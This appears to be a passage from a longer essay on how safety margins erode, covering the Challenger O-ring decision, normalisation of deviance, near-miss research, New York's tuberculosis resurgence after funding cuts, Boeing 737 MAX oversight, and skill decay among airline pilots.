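Rubber stiffens in the cold. In a bench test that Thiokol reported in June 1985, engineers squeezed an O-ring between metal plates and moved the plates apart about as fast as a real joint opens. At 100°F (38°C) the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it still had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. In a real booster, the backup ring had a good chance of sealing only during the first sixth of a second or so.

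On 27 January 1986 the forecast for the next morning's launch was 26°F. Thiokol's engineers in Utah told the company's representative at the launch site in Florida that they were worried about the seals. He alerted Marshall's staff, who arranged a conference call that evening between Utah, Marshall and the launch site. The Commission's account of the call relies heavily on participants' testimony, which mostly agrees. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F, the coldest temperature on any previous flight. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy said the data did not change the existing case for flying.

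Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch, and Boisjoly recalled that no engineer spoke in favour of it. Jerry Mason, the senior Thiokol manager present, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his recommendation. He told the Commission that Thiokol normally had to show that a booster was ready, but that night it had tried to show that the booster was not ready and "couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work".

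The reversal mattered because the engineers had little data. When Marshall asked Boisjoly to put a number on his concern, he could not. Someone also pointed out that gas had got past a ring on a 75°F flight, which seemed to show that cold was not the cause. The managers compared only the flights with damage, whose temperatures ranged from 53 to 75°F with no obvious pattern. Among all 24 flights, the field joints showed damage or heat marks on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 300. According to the Commission, neither NASA nor Thiokol had done this kind of analysis.

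The managers had some evidence for their position. Between 1978 and 1980 Thiokol had fired three test boosters on the ground with joints at 40 to 49°F, and none showed damage. Those firings were a doubtful guide because the boosters lay on their sides and the programme had since changed both the putty and the leak check. Nobody had fired a booster with seals as cold as Challenger's, which were at about 31°F. The 24 earlier flights were almost no help in judging the risk at that temperature.

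Stanley Reinartz, who managed the shuttle office at Marshall, told the centre's director about Thiokol's concerns that evening but decided not to tell the manager of the whole shuttle programme, at NASA's Johnson Space Center. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that officials would have approved the launch if they had known all the facts.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared the decisions to "a kind of Russian roulette". The comparison is apt but slightly unfair. A player who knows that one chamber in six is loaded, and spins the cylinder each time, learns nothing from surviving a round. NASA didn't know its odds, so each successful flight was some evidence that the risk was low. But it was much weaker evidence than the managers thought, and the burnt rings were evidence that the risk was high.

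### Normalisation of deviance

The Commission put much of the blame on managers. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, the Commission thought that the accident was predictable and that managers at both Thiokol and Marshall failed to prevent it, although they either knew how dangerous the joints were or ought to have known.

In 1996 the sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation, which she called the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from a safety standard as normal because no disaster has followed. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) describes a cycle in which people judge each new departure against the last one they accepted instead of against the original standard. According to Barkett and colleagues, Vaughan held that the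 people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe.

The history of the seals mostly supports Vaughan. NASA and Thiokol discussed the damage in official reviews, wrote down their reasons for accepting it and signed the waivers. Even Boisjoly had a technical reason for flying in normal weather. He testified that his "comfort basis" for continuing was a bench test in which the backup ring kept contact during the first moments after ignition.

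But her account does not excuse everything. In February 1985 Thiokol and Marshall prepared an 18-page analysis that identified cold as a concern. By the top-level review, it had shrunk to a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. The chart cited the backup ring as a reason to fly, although NASA had officially stopped counting on that ring more than two years earlier. Senior officials could hardly notice that the standard was slipping if their subordinates left out the evidence. Schedule and cost pressure probably also made the reassuring interpretation more attractive.

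NASA repeated much of this with Columbia, which broke up on its return from orbit on 1 February 2003. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and punctured the wing. Sedlar and colleagues report that investigators found foam loss on at least 30 earlier missions, and that NASA had downgraded it from an in-flight anomaly to an "action item" months before the accident. They also describe an analysis of NASA's records in which anomaly reports fell over time before each disaster. The researchers thought that staff had mostly got used to the anomalies instead of fixing them. This is plausible, but the number of reports alone can't confirm it, because fixing the problems would also have led to fewer reports.

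The decline does not seem inevitable. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, the management researcher Peter Madsen found that NASA catalogued near misses better when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of a project.

### Evidence beyond the shuttle

Researchers choose case studies of disasters because they ended badly, which is a selection bias that experiments can avoid. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss, in which luck prevented a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure.

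A second set of experiments looked at how near misses affect people's later choices. In one, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants data on past failures and gave some an extra paragraph about near misses. Those who read the extra paragraph were more likely to choose the riskier option.

Dillon and Tinsley found that participants felt safer after a near miss even though they did not necessarily think that failure had become less likely. Someone who learns that a system has survived several close calls might reasonably lower their estimate of how often it fails, but Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation and found that it did not fit well. If this is right, giving people correct probabilities may not be enough to keep them careful.

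Expertise does not seem to protect people much. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes later experiments with the public and with specialists in risk and natural disasters. In both groups, people who had been through a near miss chose less flood insurance and were less willing to evacuate before a hurricane. Choices about imaginary hurricanes are an imperfect guide to a launch decision, where colleagues argue and careers are at stake. But the NASA staff in the 2008 study were at least judging a familiar kind of decision.

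Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. People who saw the same event as a disaster that almost occurred would have reason to be more careful.

In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied organisations around the world that launched rockets into orbit between 1957 and 2004. They found that these organisations learned more effectively from failures than from successes, and that the knowledge gained from successes faded sooner. A long run of successes may therefore leave an organisation less well prepared than its record suggests.

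The comparison is harder to interpret than an experiment because a failed launch brings a lesson but also an investigation, and often money and new managers. An organisation that failed through bad luck will also tend to do better next time by chance. Still, rocket failures are hard to hide, so the basic data should be better than in most industries.

Sedlar and colleagues reviewed research on normalisation of deviance in high-risk industries. They searched four databases in February 2021, found 147 unique papers and kept 33, covering fields such as medicine, oil and gas, railways, aviation and firefighting. The examples include clinicians who disconnected monitors before a patient had fully woken up, to free the operating room sooner, and train drivers who passed so many caution signals on an ordinary journey that the signals came to mean little to them.

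The papers emphasized different causes in different industries. Eleven of the 14 healthcare papers discussed production pressure, but only three discussed people getting used to risk, compared with eight of the nine papers on energy, chemical and other process industries. Sedlar and colleagues suggest that differences in regulation and in attitudes to blame may make the problem less visible in medicine.

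The review shows that people in many industries recognise the pattern, but it cannot show how often relaxing a rule leads to an accident, because nobody counted the cases in which it did no harm. Barkett and colleagues are too generous in citing it as consistent evidence of the process in every sector it examined. The reviewers searched for papers that used the term or a close variant, so the papers they kept were likely to describe it. Of the 33 papers, 21 relied on secondary data and many were purely conceptual. A single researcher coded the text.

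### When a rule really is too strict

Relaxing a safeguard is probably justified in many cases. Engineers who know little about a new technology tend to set wide margins, and experience should allow them to reduce some. Unnecessary precautions waste money and time, and they can kill people when they delay an operation or a rescue. Sedlar and colleagues note that in medicine and firefighting, too much caution can be as deadly as too little. An organisation that never relaxed a rule would also teach its staff that many rules are pointless, which would make them less likely to follow the important ones.

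Relaxing a rule after good experience is often correct and does not in itself show that standards are slipping. The change is justified when it relies on a test of the margin, meaning how far conditions can worsen before the safeguard fails and how likely they are to get that bad. In normalisation of deviance, people rely instead on the fact that nothing has gone wrong.

Arizona's cotton growers made a change of this kind when they stopped planting refuges, because sterile moths now served the same purpose and inspectors kept looking for the pest. If the 86,413 clean bolls the inspectors opened were a fair sample, the same 3/*n* calculation suggests that fewer than about one boll in 29,000 was infested, a much lower limit than 24 shuttle flights could support.

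NASA's case complicates this distinction because Thiokol had also tested a margin. It cut pieces out of a ring and found that the damaged ring could still hold pressure. But the danger in the cold was that a ring would move too slowly to seal. The bench test in June 1985 did examine that danger, and the ring did badly at 50°F. A margin test can justify relaxing a rule only if it covers the way the safeguard is likely to fail, in the conditions where people will use it.

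Setting the limit before the results come in also helps. NASA had calculated that a ring could lose at most 0.090 inches, so when one lost 0.171 inches, that should have discredited the calculation for every joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, put this to Mulloy. He replied that the cause was a leak check at too low a pressure, which had already been corrected on later flights. He may have been right about the nozzle joint, but a limit will never stop an organisation that can find a new explanation each time the limit is exceeded.

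The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin. If those who want to relax a safeguard must show that doing so is safe, missing data counts against the change. On the night before Challenger's launch, the lack of data was instead taken as a reason to go ahead. Writing about AI companies, Barkett and colleagues recommend treating earlier successes as "precedent rather than proof", and the same advice would have suited the shuttle.

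These conditions are hard to meet, and some safeguards are difficult to test to their limit without causing the accident they are meant to prevent. Where a full test is impossible, an operator can relax the rule at one site first, keep a substitute safeguard in place and watch for early damage. If even that is too dangerous, the operator has little choice but to keep the rule and accept that it may be stricter than necessary.

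## How money, staff and oversight are withdrawn

Many safeguards disappear because a budget shrinks, a post stays empty, or a regulator hands some of its checks to the company it regulates. This can happen even when nobody involved believes the safeguard is unnecessary, and with much less discussion than there was about the space shuttle's seals, which NASA's managers argued about for years.

### Why prevention is easy to cut

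An organization's accounts show what a safeguard costs every year, but nobody can say which accidents it prevented or when they would have happened.

Suppose a yearly inspection costs $100,000 and dropping it adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident each year. If the accident would cost $500 million, the inspection prevents an average loss of $500,000 a year, five times its price. A manager who cancels it and stays in the job for five years saves $500,000 and has a 99.5 per cent chance of leaving before the decision causes an accident. If ten managers in different departments make similar cuts and the risks add up, the chance of five years without an accident from any of them is still about 95 per cent, so the cuts will probably look successful even though they lose the company money on average.

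After the financial crisis began in 2007, 40 per cent of American health departments lost a quarter of their staff to budget cuts, according to Scientific American's *Recession Forces Districts to Cut Back on Lifesaving Vaccinations*. Governments cut many other things in a recession, though, so this doesn't show that they cut prevention more than the rest of the budget.

### Rasmussen's three boundaries

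The best-known model of how such savings accumulate comes from Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, starts from the fact that people have a lot of freedom in how they do their jobs, even with detailed instructions. He pictures that freedom as a space with three boundaries. The organisation fails economically past the first, and the workload becomes unacceptable past the second. The third is the boundary of acceptable performance, and people who cross it can lose control of the hazard and have an accident.

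Managers push for efficiency to avoid economic failure, and this production pressure contributed to Millstone's decline. Staff look for ways to save effort to avoid overload. Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021) points out that these two pressures together move work towards the boundary of acceptable performance. Managers see the accounts every month and staff feel tired every day, but an unsafe practice may give no warning until an accident happens.

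People try small variations in their work, which Rasmussen compares to Brownian motion, the random jostling of particles in a gas. They keep the variations that save time or money, so the random steps add up to a steady shift in how they work.

Layers of protection make the migration harder to notice. When someone bypasses one of several safeguards, the others still work and nothing visible happens. One department's risk of an accident also depends on which safeguards other departments have already bypassed, and its staff usually don't know which those are. Rasmussen concludes that systems with many layers of protection are likely to degrade over time where cost pressure dominates.

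He illustrates this with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Different people had made the decisions about the ship's stability, its cargo, its passenger numbers, its timetable and its transfer to the Zeebrugge route. Each tried to save money or time in one part of the business, and none could see how the decisions combined. Together, those decisions meant that one ordinary slip by a crew member was enough to capsize the ship.

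Captains had asked the company for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were open. Such a light would probably have prevented this disaster, whatever the other departments had done. Rasmussen therefore seems too pessimistic in arguing that, if some extra precaution had prevented the slip, something else would very likely have caused the accident later.

Safety campaigns counter cost pressure only while someone keeps running them. Wider safety margins help less than engineers expect because people adapt and use them up. He preferred to show people the boundary of safe operation and let them practise near it, because he thought working close to a known boundary might be safer than relying on a large margin that erodes unpredictably.

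Rasmussen's model explains why each saving looks rational to the person making it, but it is less convincing as a general law. He supports it with court reports on the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, and does not count the companies that faced the same pressures without a disaster. Economic pressure also doesn't always increase danger. American reactors did no worse on safety after they moved to companies selling power at market prices.

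### Drift, and the difficulty of testing it

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker developed a similar idea in his book *Drift into Failure* (2011). He uses "drift" to mean that everyday practice gradually moves away from the safe practice first intended, in steps that each look reasonable. Dekker emphasises scarce resources, competition, technology that nobody fully understands, and regulators who approve each step because it differs so little from the last.

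Alaska Airlines flight 261 crashed off California in January 2000, killing 88 people. A large screw that adjusted the tail had worn out because it had too little grease. When this family of aircraft was new, mechanics greased the part about every 300 flight hours. By 1996 the airline had extended the interval to about 2,550 hours in a series of steps, each of which followed accepted procedures.

Critics object that drift is hard to identify before an accident, though easy to find afterwards. Every organisation changes its practices in small steps, and most never have a disaster. When an airline doubles a maintenance interval, people call it efficiency unless an aircraft crashes, and then they call it drift. Because the theory fits both outcomes, it can't predict which one will happen.

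The objection is good, but it applies more to some uses of the idea of drift than to others. An airline can measure how fast a screw wears, decide in advance how much wear is too much, and check whether longer maintenance intervals bring the screw closer to that limit, so drift in that one part is a testable claim. It is much harder to say in advance how far a company's "culture" can move before it becomes dangerous.

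A fairer test of the wider idea needs a safeguard that lost its funding and later got it back, with records of the harm throughout. New York City's tuberculosis programme comes fairly close to meeting these conditions.

### Tuberculosis in New York

Tuberculosis is a bacterial disease that spreads through the air and usually attacks the lungs. Antibiotics cure most patients, but the treatment takes months, and many people feel well long before it has killed all the bacteria. Patients who stop early can fall ill again and infect others, and their surviving bacteria are more likely to resist the drugs. The main safeguard is therefore the clinic and outreach workers who keep track of patients until they finish treatment.

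These figures come from the New York City Health Department's *New York City Annual Tuberculosis (TB) Summary 2025* (2026) and the New York City Department of Health's *Tuberculosis in New York City, 2000* (2001). Multidrug-resistant cases resist at least the two most important drugs.

| Year | Cases | Cases per 100,000 people | Multidrug-resistant cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2,590 | 32.8 | Not listed |
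| 1980 | 1,514 | 21.4 | Not listed |
| 1990 | 3,506 | 47.9 | Not listed |
| 1992 | 3,811 | 52.0 | 441 |
| 2000 | 1,311 | 16.4 | 24 |
| 2020 | 444 | 5.0 | 6 |
| 2024 | 832 | 9.5 | 14 |
| 2025 | 743 | 8.4 | 10 |

New York spent about $40 million a year on tuberculosis between 1968 and 1973, but then lost federal, city and state funding. *The U-shaped Curve of Concern*, an editorial by a New Jersey lung specialist (Reichman, 1991), reports that the federal government replaced its dedicated tuberculosis grants between 1970 and 1972 with general grants that states could spend on other things. The city's own fiscal crisis followed, and by 1978 spending had fallen to between $23 million and $25 million, before adjusting for inflation. In 1979 the state ended a contract that had paid for half the programme. Direct federal support fell from $1.4 million to $283,000 the next year.

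The cuts looked harmless for most of that time. The city's tuberculosis rate reached a record low in 1978, several years after the cuts began. *Tuberculosis in New York City* (Frieden, Fujiwara and colleagues, 1995) reports that by 1992 the number of patients had nearly tripled and the share with drug-resistant bacteria had more than doubled.

*Resurgent tuberculosis in New York City* (Brudney and Dobkin, 1991) followed 224 patients admitted to a large public hospital in the first nine months of 1988. The hospital discharged 178 of them before they had finished treatment, and 89 per cent of those disappeared from follow-up without completing it. Within a year, 48 were back in hospital with active tuberculosis. Doctors discharged 40 of these on treatment again, and at least 35 disappeared a second time. This hospital's patients were unusually troubled. Across the whole city, about 40 per cent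 of patients in 1989 did not complete treatment, according to *Could a tuberculosis epidemic occur in London* (Hayward and Coker, 2000).

Officials recognised in 1987 that they needed to act, but did not put a clear plan into effect until 1992. Poor information was one reason for the slow response. Hayward and Coker note that early in the epidemic the city did not routinely collect data on drug resistance, HIV or whether patients finished treatment, and that people wrongly assumed tuberculosis was mainly a problem among immigrants.

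The recovery relied heavily on directly observed therapy, in which a health worker watches the patient swallow the drugs. The programme grew from fewer than 100 patients to nearly 1,300 between 1992 and 1994, and cases fell by 21 per cent. Hospitals also built isolation rooms and had 400 by 1997. By 2000, cases had fallen about 65 per cent from their peak, and multidrug-resistant cases about 94 per cent.

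By 1995 the tuberculosis epidemic had cost more than $1 billion. *The impact of New York City's 1975 fiscal crisis* (Freudenberg, Fahs and colleagues, 2006) compares $10 billion saved during the fiscal crisis with more than $59 billion spent afterwards on controlling epidemics. That larger total covers HIV and homicide as well as tuberculosis, and the city would have had to spend some of it even without the cuts, so it is a poor estimate of what the tuberculosis cuts alone cost.

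### Cuts, HIV or poverty?

Tuberculosis might have come back even if efforts to control it had been fully funded. HIV spread through the city in the same years, and it makes people who carry the tuberculosis bacterium far more likely to fall ill. Homelessness was rising too, and crowded shelters help the disease spread.

HIV was clearly a major cause of the increase in tuberculosis. Hayward and Coker attribute the rapid rise in multidrug-resistant disease mainly to spread among HIV patients in hospitals. But HIV cannot easily account for the whole increase. Of the 3,811 tuberculosis patients in 1992, 1,281 were known to have HIV. The other 2,530 cases were still two-thirds more than the total for 1980. This comparison is rough, because some patients were never tested for HIV and some without the virus caught tuberculosis from people who had it.

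The timing also suggests a cause earlier than the AIDS epidemic. The tuberculosis rate rose from 17.2 per 100,000 in 1978 to 21.4 in 1980, the year before doctors first described AIDS. However, the two rates may be based on different population figures, and HIV was probably already spreading unnoticed.

Half of Brudney and Dobkin's patients had HIV or AIDS, but those with AIDS or a related illness were less likely than the others to abandon treatment. Homelessness and alcoholism made people more likely to abandon it. So HIV increased the number of people who needed treatment, but it does not explain why so many failed to finish.

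*Neighborhood poverty and the resurgence of tuberculosis in New York City, 1984-1992* compared 5,482 small areas and found that tuberculosis was about a third more common for every ten-point increase in the poverty rate. The relationship held after the researchers adjusted for AIDS, race and the share of residents born abroad. Areas where incomes fell during the 1980s had larger increases in tuberculosis.

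The recovery is the best evidence that the programme mattered. Between 1992 and 1994, cases fell by more than 20 per cent among homeless people and among people with HIV, although homelessness and HIV both persisted in the city and the most effective HIV drugs did not arrive until 1996. Cases rose among elderly and foreign-born residents, whose illness usually comes from an infection they caught many years earlier. Better treatment of current patients should reduce illness from new infections long before illness from old ones, so we would expect this pattern if the programme worked. Frieden and his colleagues were assessing a programme they had helped to run, but they also checked the reporting system and found very few missed cases.

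Evidence from other countries is consistent with this but weaker. *The Impact of Economic Crises on Communicable Disease Transmission and Control*, a systematic review, describes a study in which countries that took loans from the International Monetary Fund had lower public spending, fewer doctors and a 13.9 per cent increase in new tuberculosis cases. Countries usually take such loans because they are already in an economic crisis, so the effects of the spending cuts are hard to separate from those of the crisis.

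New York's cuts probably did the most damage in combination with the other causes of the epidemic. HIV and homelessness produced many more patients who were infectious and hard to keep in treatment, and the city had already lost much of the staff who would have looked for them. Each cause made the others worse, so nobody can say exactly how much each one contributed.

### The U-shaped curve of concern

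Reichman thought that New York had followed a common pattern in public health. A programme works and cases fall, the need for it seems less urgent, governments cut its funding, and the disease returns. He called this the "U-shaped curve of concern", because a graph of cases falls, flattens and rises again. He cited a paper he had given at a conference in 1972 for the phrase, before New York's fiscal crisis, so he did not invent the pattern to fit the epidemic.

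He also wrote that the disease returns "in proportion to the diminished resources", but New York's experience doesn't support that part. The rate kept falling for years after the first cuts and peaked more than a decade after the deepest ones. City officials who expect a proportional response will take the years of falling rates as proof that they can safely cut further.

New York then repeated much of the cycle. In the early 1990s the tuberculosis bureau had more than 600 staff. *New York City struggling to contain rising TB cases* (Kaufman, 2023) reports that it had a budget for 240 positions by 2014 and 151 by 2023, plus a few funded by grants. The number of city clinics had fallen from ten in 2000 to three. Jay Varma, a former deputy health commissioner, told Kaufman that staffing and political commitment often fall faster than cases do. The city's own spending on tuberculosis did fall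 somewhat faster than cases between 2007 and 2018. Spending fell by 48 per cent after inflation, according to Treatment Action Group (2018), an advocacy organisation, while cases fell by 39 per cent.

A budget that shrank in proportion to cases might still be too small, because much of the work involves people who turn out not to have the disease. In 2025 doctors and laboratories reported 3,124 suspected cases to the city, which confirmed 743. Its staff also identified 4,288 people who had been near a potentially infectious patient.

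Cases reached a low of 444 in 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting diagnosis, and then rose to 832 in 2024, the most since 2008. Some signs fit a second epidemic caused by cuts, but they do not prove one. Staff told Kaufman about an infectious patient who waited more than a week for an evaluation that should happen within three days under the bureau's manual.

But the rise looks different from the one in the 1980s. More than 100,000 migrants have arrived in the city since spring 2022, and 90 per cent of patients in 2025 were born outside the United States. Genetic tests closely matched only 14 per cent of that year's cases to another case, which suggests that most patients did not catch the disease recently in New York. Only 3 per cent were known to have HIV. The essential safeguard, getting patients to finish treatment, has also mostly held, since 83 per cent of the patients from 2024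 finished and 7 per cent dropped out of contact.

Cases then fell by 89 in 2025. Cases among people who had been in the country for less than a year fell by 84, so a change in migration probably explains much of the decline. The New York City Health Department also worries that some residents are avoiding doctors because of cost or their immigration status, in which case part of the decline may be due to undiagnosed cases.

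### The regulator and the Boeing 737 MAX

Outside oversight is meant to catch decline that insiders have stopped noticing. It can weaken for the same reasons as any other safeguard, and regulators face the added difficulty that the people who know most about a new machine usually work for its manufacturer.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long authorised some of manufacturers' own employees to check on its behalf that designs meet the rules. Airlines became much safer over decades in which the FAA delegated a good deal of this work, so delegation is not always dangerous. But safe delegation depends on those employees being free to report problems and on the FAA keeping enough experts to understand their reports.

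The 737 MAX strained the arrangement. To compete with Airbus's new A320neo, Boeing updated a design first certified in 1967 instead of designing a new aircraft. The new engines were larger and sat differently on the wing, which changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

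MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so if that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down during normal flight. The first version was more limited. It worked only at high speed, needed a signal that the aircraft was under unusual force, and could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation and removed the need for the force signal. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about these changes, but key certification engineers later said they had not.

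On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot riding in the cockpit worked out what to do, and the crew cut the power to the stabiliser and landed safely. The captain did not record in the maintenance log how they had saved the aircraft. The next day, another crew took off in the same plane. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

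In December 2018 the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying and relied on new instructions to pilots while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, another faulty reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and all 157 people aboard died. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had suspended MAX flights.

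*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, found that Boeing had not classified MCAS as a safety-critical system, a classification that would have brought closer FAA scrutiny, and had concealed its existence from pilots. One of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. An alert that should have told crews when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet, and Boeing kept delivering aircraft after learning this.

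The delegated checks had partly worked. In 2016 a Boeing employee acting for the FAA raised concerns inside the company about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, the two problems that later brought down both aircraft. Boeing did not make adequate changes, and the employee did not tell the FAA. In 2013 another such employee had agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an older system, which would avoid extra certification work and pilot training.

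The committee also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts. It called this regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. In a draft FAA safety survey from 2020, 49 per cent of the employees who responded doubted that the agency would address safety concerns, and 43 per cent thought it delegated too much.

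Democratic staff wrote the report, and it sometimes reads more like a prosecution than an engineering inquiry. The survey dates from after the crashes, so it can't show that oversight had been better twenty years earlier. Other failures contributed too. A Florida repair shop had rebuilt the Lion Air sensor, and investigators rejected the photographs a mechanic offered as proof that he had installed it properly. Still, a good certification process should assume that sensors will sometimes fail, and the concerns from 2016 show that someone formally responsible for safety had seen the danger in time.

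Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX had complied with the regulations. The committee reasonably took that as evidence that the regulations were flawed. But if the MAX did comply, stricter enforcement of the same rules might not have prevented the crashes.

### After the crashes

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can control the aircraft without a pilot's command. The act also gives the agency a say in which of the manufacturers' employees act on its behalf, and penalises supervisors who interfere with them. In 2024, the FAA required aircraft manufacturers to run safety management systems, which are formal programmes for finding and correcting hazards.

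In February 2024, an expert panel set up under the Act found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit that does the FAA's delegated work had made retaliation against its members less likely, but that managers could still punish them through pay and the order of layoffs. The panel also found that senior managers and other employees viewed the company's safety culture very differently.

The new law did not end manufacturing faults at Boeing. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an almost new 737 MAX over Oregon, though nobody died. Boeing workers had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place, and they left no record of the work. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2025 that Boeing had given its staff inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and that the FAA had failed to make the company correct repeated faults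 of this kind. Stricter certification of designs could not have caught the missing bolts, so the accident is weak evidence about whether that part of the reform worked. But it shows that oversight of manufacturing was still weak five years after the crashes.

After the blowout, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, and it raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. In 2019, it had stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume issuing the certificates, but only every other week, with the FAA issuing the rest. The FAA said this would give its inspectors more time to watch the production line.

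## How expertise is lost

Money can restore many of the safeguards that budget cuts remove. New York brought tuberculosis back under control within a few years of funding the work properly, partly because doctors still knew how to treat the disease. Recovery is harder when the knowledge has been lost. People forget skills they do not use, organisations lose knowledge when staff leave, and automation can deprive its human supervisors of the practice they need.

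### Skills that fade without practice

Army reservists and disaster teams may train once or twice a year for work they might have to do tomorrow. To find out how much people forget in between, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, collected 189 results from 53 articles about people who had learned a skill and then stopped using it. They set aside 11 extreme results and expressed the rest as an effect size:

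*d* = (average score after the gap − average score straight after training) / standard deviation.

A *d* of −1 means that the average score fell by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. Across all the results, the average fell by 0.95 standard deviations. The paper's abstract gives a loss of 1.4 after gaps of more than a year, although its table gives about 1.3, and only three results cover gaps that long. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of 1.3 would leave the average person doing worse than about nine in ten of those who had just finished training. *d* does not measure the percentage of performance lost, though Arthur and colleagues describe it that way at one point.

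Longer gaps in practice did not always bring larger losses. Losses averaged 1.5 after gaps of one to two weeks but 0.65 after gaps of one to three months, probably because different studies tested different tasks. More than half of the results came from gaps of a week or less, and 88 per cent of the original results came from laboratories. So the review is good evidence that unused skills fade, but it is a poor guide to how fast an engineer or a surgeon loses them over several years.

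A much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 457 reports on skills that involve movement and gives a better idea of how quickly they fade. On average, people lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed they had gained after about 13 months. At those rates, someone who refreshes a skill once a year will have lost well over half of the gain in accuracy by the next session.

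Arthur and colleagues also found that accuracy declined more than speed, with average losses of 1.00 and 0.32. Someone returning from a long break may still work quickly but make more mistakes, and a supervisor who judges by how fluent the work looks could be reassured. Performance declined more on mental tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, than on physical ones, with losses of 1.15 and 0.75.

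The evidence is less clear about fixed sequences of steps, such as pre-flight checks and many emergency procedures. Arthur and colleagues expected people to forget these sequences faster than continuous tasks, such as tracking a target, but found the opposite. They suspected this was because most of the continuous tasks in their data were mental ones. Another meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found greater losses for fixed sequences.

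### What airline pilots retain

Pilots are useful for studying how expertise is lost because they can spend thousands of hours in the cockpit while a computer does much of the flying. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and then kept them from flying for four months. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of where they were.

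Airline pilots have a different problem, since they fly constantly but rarely do certain tasks themselves. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and took away the automation in stages. The pilots averaged 17,844 flight hours. All had practised flying without automation early in their training, but only two said they still sometimes flew with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer) turned off.

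The pilots had mostly kept their handling skills. They missed some speeds and altitudes but did not do significantly worse overall when flying by hand. Oddly, when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, they strayed from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases with the flight director on, but in only 2 of 32 with it off. Partial automation may have been harder to manage than none, at least in a busy part of the flight.

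The pilots had much more trouble navigating by older radio beacons without the flight computer, a skill none of them still practised. Nearly all could tune the equipment and reach the beacon, so they had not forgotten how it worked. But seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing if they could not see the runway, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six then failed to fly the heading printed on the chart. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a significant error.

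Casner and colleagues then made some of the instruments fail and switched off the system that normally warns the crew. At least 15 of the 16 pilots noticed each failure and said so, but they often did not handle it correctly. When the pilot's altimeter went wrong, the five pilots who did not check it against the other altimeters in the cockpit all strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading became unreliable, 15 pilots flew the aircraft close to a stall, in which the wings stop producing enough lift. Half of the group set off the stall alarm at least four times, and one pilot set it off 13 times.

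The researchers also interrupted the pilots about every two minutes to ask what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and set off more stall alarms. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may lose their mental skills unless they actively follow what the computer is doing. If so, pilots could stay sharp without switching the automation off. But a correlation in 16 people cannot show this, since pilots who concentrate better may be better both at following the computer and at flying without it.

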